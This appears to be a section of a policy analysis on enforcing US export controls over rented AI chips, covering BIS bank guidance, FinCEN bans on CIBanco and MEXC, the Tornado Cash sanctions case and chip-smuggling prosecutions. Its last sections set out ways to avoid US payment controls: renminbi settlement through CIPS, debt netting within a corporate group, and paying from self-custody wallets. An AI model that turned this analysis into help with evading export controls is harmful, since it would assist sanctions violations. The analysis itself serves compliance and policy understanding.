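Export law can apply to a bank even when nobody in the transaction is on a list. General Prohibition Ten, a long-standing part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to finance, buy, store, use or "otherwise service" a controlled item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The prohibition also covers banks outside the United States. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the November 2026 license rule.

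For a rental above that rule's threshold, the violation would be supplying the chips without a license, or switching chips already in place to the restricted use. Paying rent isn't itself a violation. A bank would have to know that someone needed a license and didn't have one.

A loan is the clearest case. Suppose an Indonesian telecom company borrows $100 million in 2027 to buy 2,304 advanced chips, and the loan papers name a Shanghai company as the tenant. The bank is financing the chips directly and knows how many there are and who will use them. If it also knows that the supplier has no license, making the loan closely matches the conduct that General Prohibition Ten forbids.

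Processing the monthly rent payments is harder to classify. A prosecutor could argue that the bank is helping to "service" the chips, since the prohibition covers servicing an item "in whole or in part". The bank could answer that handling a customer's payment does not service a chip. No public case against a bank over cloud rent appears to have tested either argument.

Before the February 17, 2027 licensing deadline for existing data centers, rent for the services they already provided should not expose a bank to liability under the new rule. The bank's exposure after that date is less clear, because General Prohibition Ten requires a violation, and BIS has not plainly said that continuing service without a license is one.

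On October 9, 2024, BIS issued guidance on what it expects of banks. K2 Integrity's *First Ever Targeted Guidance on Financial Institutions Compliance with Export Administration Regulations* describes it as the first guidance BIS has issued on its own specifically for banks. According to Paul, Weiss, BIS also indicated, apparently for the first time, that it could bring cases against banks directly.

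BIS recommends that banks check customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterward. If a customer is listed, the bank should find out whether the customer deals in controlled goods and, if so, ask it to certify that it has adequate controls. BIS recommends screening payments in real time only against certain names, including people and companies that have lost their export privileges, Chinese military-intelligence organizations and part of the Entity List. It does not expect banks to examine every payment for export violations before sending it.

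For everything else, BIS expects banks to look for warning signs after a payment and to resolve serious ones before handling another for the same customer. One serious sign is a customer who refuses to identify the end user or the company's owners. Another is a payment that was due to come from a country of concern but is rerouted at the last minute through a different country or company. A bank could resolve such signs by asking for a copy of the BIS license.

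Under this approach the first payment normally goes through. A bank that acts after that can still stop the other 35 payments on a three-year lease with monthly rent, but it is too late to stop the single payment for a thirty-day rental.

The guidance describes best practices and imposes no new duty, but it makes it harder to claim ignorance. Like BIS's joint alerts with FinCEN, it is less useful for rentals than for goods. For example, BIS suggests checking customers against public trade data on shipments to Russia.

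### Who else can act

The table compares banks with five other places where a rental can be stopped. This assumes that someone has already identified the buyer or seller.

| Who acts | Speed | Usual legal basis | Reach outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank refusing a transfer | Seconds for a listed name, days or more after a review | Sanctions, a FinCEN order, export law or the bank's own policy | Payments that pass through a US bank, plus foreign banks that choose to comply |
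| Processor dropping a merchant | Days | Contract with the merchant | Wherever it operates, subject to local courts |
| Issuer freezing stablecoins | Minutes to hours after a decision | Sanctions, a court order or the issuer's terms | Any wallet that holds the token |
| Exchange closing an account | Minutes after a decision | Its terms and anti-money-laundering law | Its own customers, but not their private wallets |
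| Provider ending service | Minutes after a decision, unless the contract requires notice | Its terms or export law | Wherever its machines are |
| Chip maker refusing supply | Immediate for new orders, slow to affect rentals | Freedom to choose customers, or a missing license | All its direct buyers, though resellers may still supply others |

US banks can badly damage a foreign firm by refusing its transfers. In June 2025, FinCEN barred US financial institutions from moving money to or from three Mexican firms, including the bank CIBanco, over the opioid trade. The bans covered any account or cryptocurrency address the firms administered, according to Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN Issues First Transaction Ban on Certain Mexico-Based Financial Institutions* (2025). By April 2026 the Mexican government was liquidating CIBanco, and FinCEN (2026) amended its order to allow some transfers for the liquidation.

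In December 2010, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks within days of it starting to publish US diplomatic cables, without any court order. But Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that Visa's local partner, Valitor, had to reopen payments for the company that collected the donations. A processor that dropped a GPU marketplace could face similar lawsuits. It would also cut off every customer who pays there by card, and nearly all of them are probably acting lawfully.

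A stablecoin's issuer can freeze it because the token's software lets the company block an address. In March 2025 Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, froze about $28 million in wallets tied to Garantex, a Russian exchange, and Garantex suspended its services the same day. Tether is based outside the United States, as was Garantex, so a freeze can work where no US bank is involved. But this one came nearly three years after the United States sanctioned Garantex. A freeze can also be too slow to work, because Tether requires several people's approval and the first approval has sometimes been visible on the blockchain before the last, giving the target time to move the money.

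A US law from July 2025 will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. This could affect USDC payments on io.net, but it wouldn't help much with Akash's AKT, which has no issuer that can block a single wallet.

A cloud provider can stop the computing, which no financial firm can do. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, seven weeks after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft relied on its terms of service. It said it had found evidence supporting the report in its own business records, including on the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, without looking at the customer's data. A GPU provider could likewise look for evidence in invoices and usage logs. But Microsoft investigated only after the newspaper report,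 and a provider loses revenue whenever it ends a contract.

A chip maker can act much faster than the government, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and five affiliates to the Entity List seventeen months later, in November 2026, but neither step switched off the chips Megaspeed already had.

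### The action against MEXC

FinCEN most recently used its power to cut off a foreign firm against the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC Global. On November 6, 2026, it ordered US financial institutions to stop moving funds to or from the exchange. 品傳媒 noted that FinCEN announced the withdrawal of the $250 transfer proposal the same day. FinCEN issued the order under section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act, which covers foreign institutions that it finds to be of "primary money laundering concern" in connection with Russian illicit finance. It had used the same law against another crypto exchanger two years earlier, in its *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024).

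Treasury put MEXC's illicit business at $16 billion or more in *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global's Access to the U.S. Financial System*. FinCEN estimated it at $16.7 billion or more between May 2021 and May 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the $16.7 Billion Crypto Pipeline Treasury Says Helped Russia Evade Sanctions* (2026). That total included about $1.87 billion in transactions with exposure to Iran and $1.99 billion connected to cybercriminals. FinCEN also found about $129 million in direct transactions with Garantex after the United States sanctioned it.

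These are the government's estimates, and no court has tested them. FinCEN relied partly on blockchain analysis but did not publish the full transaction records or explain how it attributed each wallet. As Bureaucracy Times points out, the findings do not prove that MEXC knew about every transaction. MEXC had said it checked its customers, but FinCEN concluded the checks were inadequate.

The order is narrower than a sanctions listing. US firms have to refuse transfers, while an SDN listing would also have frozen MEXC's property within US reach. *Treasury Is Cutting MEXC Off From U.S. Banks* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the order leaves customers' wallets on MEXC intact. Other exchanges still reacted almost at once. By November 12, four weeks before the ban was due to begin, some were holding or refusing transfers from MEXC, according to *MEXC Is Being Cut Off From US Banks* (Stone, 2026).

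On December 4, FinCEN postponed the start of the ban from December 10 to January 9, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026). The ban will now start nine weeks after FinCEN signed the order, which is enough time to complete two thirty-day GPU rentals.

MEXC's home regulator, the Seychelles Financial Services Authority, said in *FSA Takes Enforcement Action Against MX Global Ltd* that it could not help people recover funds because the platform's operator had no license in Seychelles.

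Nothing in the published accounts of the case concerns rented GPUs, and the ban would not necessarily stop a rental. If the engineer who rented eight H100s on Akash had bought his AKT on MEXC, the exchange would have sent the coins to his own wallet, and he would have paid from there. Neither step requires a US firm. The ban would matter if he tried to fund his MEXC account from a US bank.

FinCEN also couldn't simply reuse the order against a GPU seller in Malaysia, because Section 9714 covers money and the institutions that handle it, and requires a link to Russian illicit finance.

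### Can the government sanction software?

A decentralized marketplace raises a further difficulty because customers deal partly with software. The main US case on this concerns Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. OFAC put it on the SDN list in August 2022, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The listing included the addresses of the programs that did the mixing.

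Tornado Cash's developers had given up the ability to change many of these programs in 2020, so neither they nor OFAC could stop the programs from mixing anyone's coins. Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses but could not switch off the programs.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury Department, with funding from the US exchange Coinbase. The law behind the listing lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Treasury argued that Tornado Cash was an organization made up of its founders, developers and token holders, and that the programs were its property, much as a vending machine is property even when it works without an attendant. The users replied that nobody owned the programs, because nobody could sell them, change them or stop others from using them.

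A trial judge sided with Treasury in 2023. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision, holding that something no one can own or control is not property and that OFAC had therefore exceeded its authority by blocking the permanent programs. The judges recognized the danger of money laundering but said only Congress could update the 1977 sanctions law. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

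The ruling did not cover programs that someone can still change, and it did not protect people from punishment. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

The decision probably wouldn't help Akash much. Its token holders can vote to change how the network works, as they did when they approved the token's move to Solana, and the GPUs are ordinary property with owners. OFAC could list an owner, or the company behind the website, if either met the criteria of a sanctions program. But no program appears to cover renting chips to Chinese companies as such.

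### Bank transfers in chip-smuggling cases

Prosecutors have cited payments in cases against people who shipped chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Investigators found that Hsu and his company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

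The transfers showed who was paying for chips when the paperwork listed another destination. Prosecutors used a similar mismatch in an August 2025 complaint against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. ALX had shipped goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but apparently received no money from them. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid ALX instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. The receiving bank would have seen a Chinese payer, but it would have needed the export records to notice that the goods were supposedly going elsewhere.

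That payment arrived nineteen months before the complaint. Hsu's transfers also became public only after the shipments. Neither announcement says a bank's alert started the investigation, though a confidential SAR could have contributed.

In a Florida case, agents stopped two shipments after two earlier ones, with a total of 400 A100s, had reached China by January 2025. The November 2025 indictment describes about $3.9 million in wire transfers from China and charges some of them as money laundering. In its account of the case, the Justice Department doesn't say whether the transfers or other evidence led agents to intervene.

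Late discovery is less of a problem with a rental than with a smuggled chip, which can keep working in China for years after investigators find the payment. If they discover an unlicensed three-year lease after nineteen months, the provider can still cut off access for the remaining seventeen. However, the violation may be harder to prove, because when the tenant has a real contract and a true invoice, there is no false customs form to use as evidence.

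### Payments that US banks never handle

US control over foreign payments depends largely on the dollar. A Shenzhen company and a Malaysian data center can agree to use renminbi instead. Their banks could then settle the bill through China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, and no US bank would see the payment or be able to refuse it.

General Prohibition Ten would still apply in principle to a Chinese or Malaysian bank that knowingly financed a violation. But BIS would have to learn of the payment, prove what the bank knew and find a penalty that would affect it. The US government can threaten to cut off a bank's access to dollars, but this works best on banks that need dollars. In 2012 Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun over its business with Iran, and the bank kept handling trade between China and Iran in other currencies for years.

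Payments within a corporate group leave even less to block. Suppose the Shenzhen parent owes its Singapore subsidiary $130,000 for GPU time, and the subsidiary owes the parent $120,000 for software development. They can offset these debts and transfer only the $10,000 difference. The subsidiary might also pay for the GPUs from its own sales abroad, so that no money leaves China. In either case, the subsidiary still has to pay the outside provider, and a bank can see that payment. If the group owns the data center, it can also record the rent as a bookkeeping entry.

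A seller with no American owners, staff, lenders or bank accounts has little reason to fear a US bank or card company. But it still needs chips from Nvidia or AMD, which remain under US export controls wherever they are. If it loses Nvidia's trust, it can't replace Nvidia as easily as it could replace a bank.

Switching to Chinese chips doesn't fully remove the legal risk either. BIS warned in May 2025 that using, selling or financing Huawei's Ascend AI chips without permission could violate General Prohibition Ten, because the chips were probably designed or made in breach of US export controls. But BIS would struggle to enforce this against a Chinese company that rents Huawei chips from another Chinese company and pays in renminbi.

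The threat to withhold chips is strong against a company like Nscale, which has to keep buying them to fulfill its contracts. It is much weaker against an owner who already has a few thousand H100s and plans to rent them out until they fail. Such an owner may want spare parts and software updates, but won't need newer Nvidia chips until customers stop renting the H100s.
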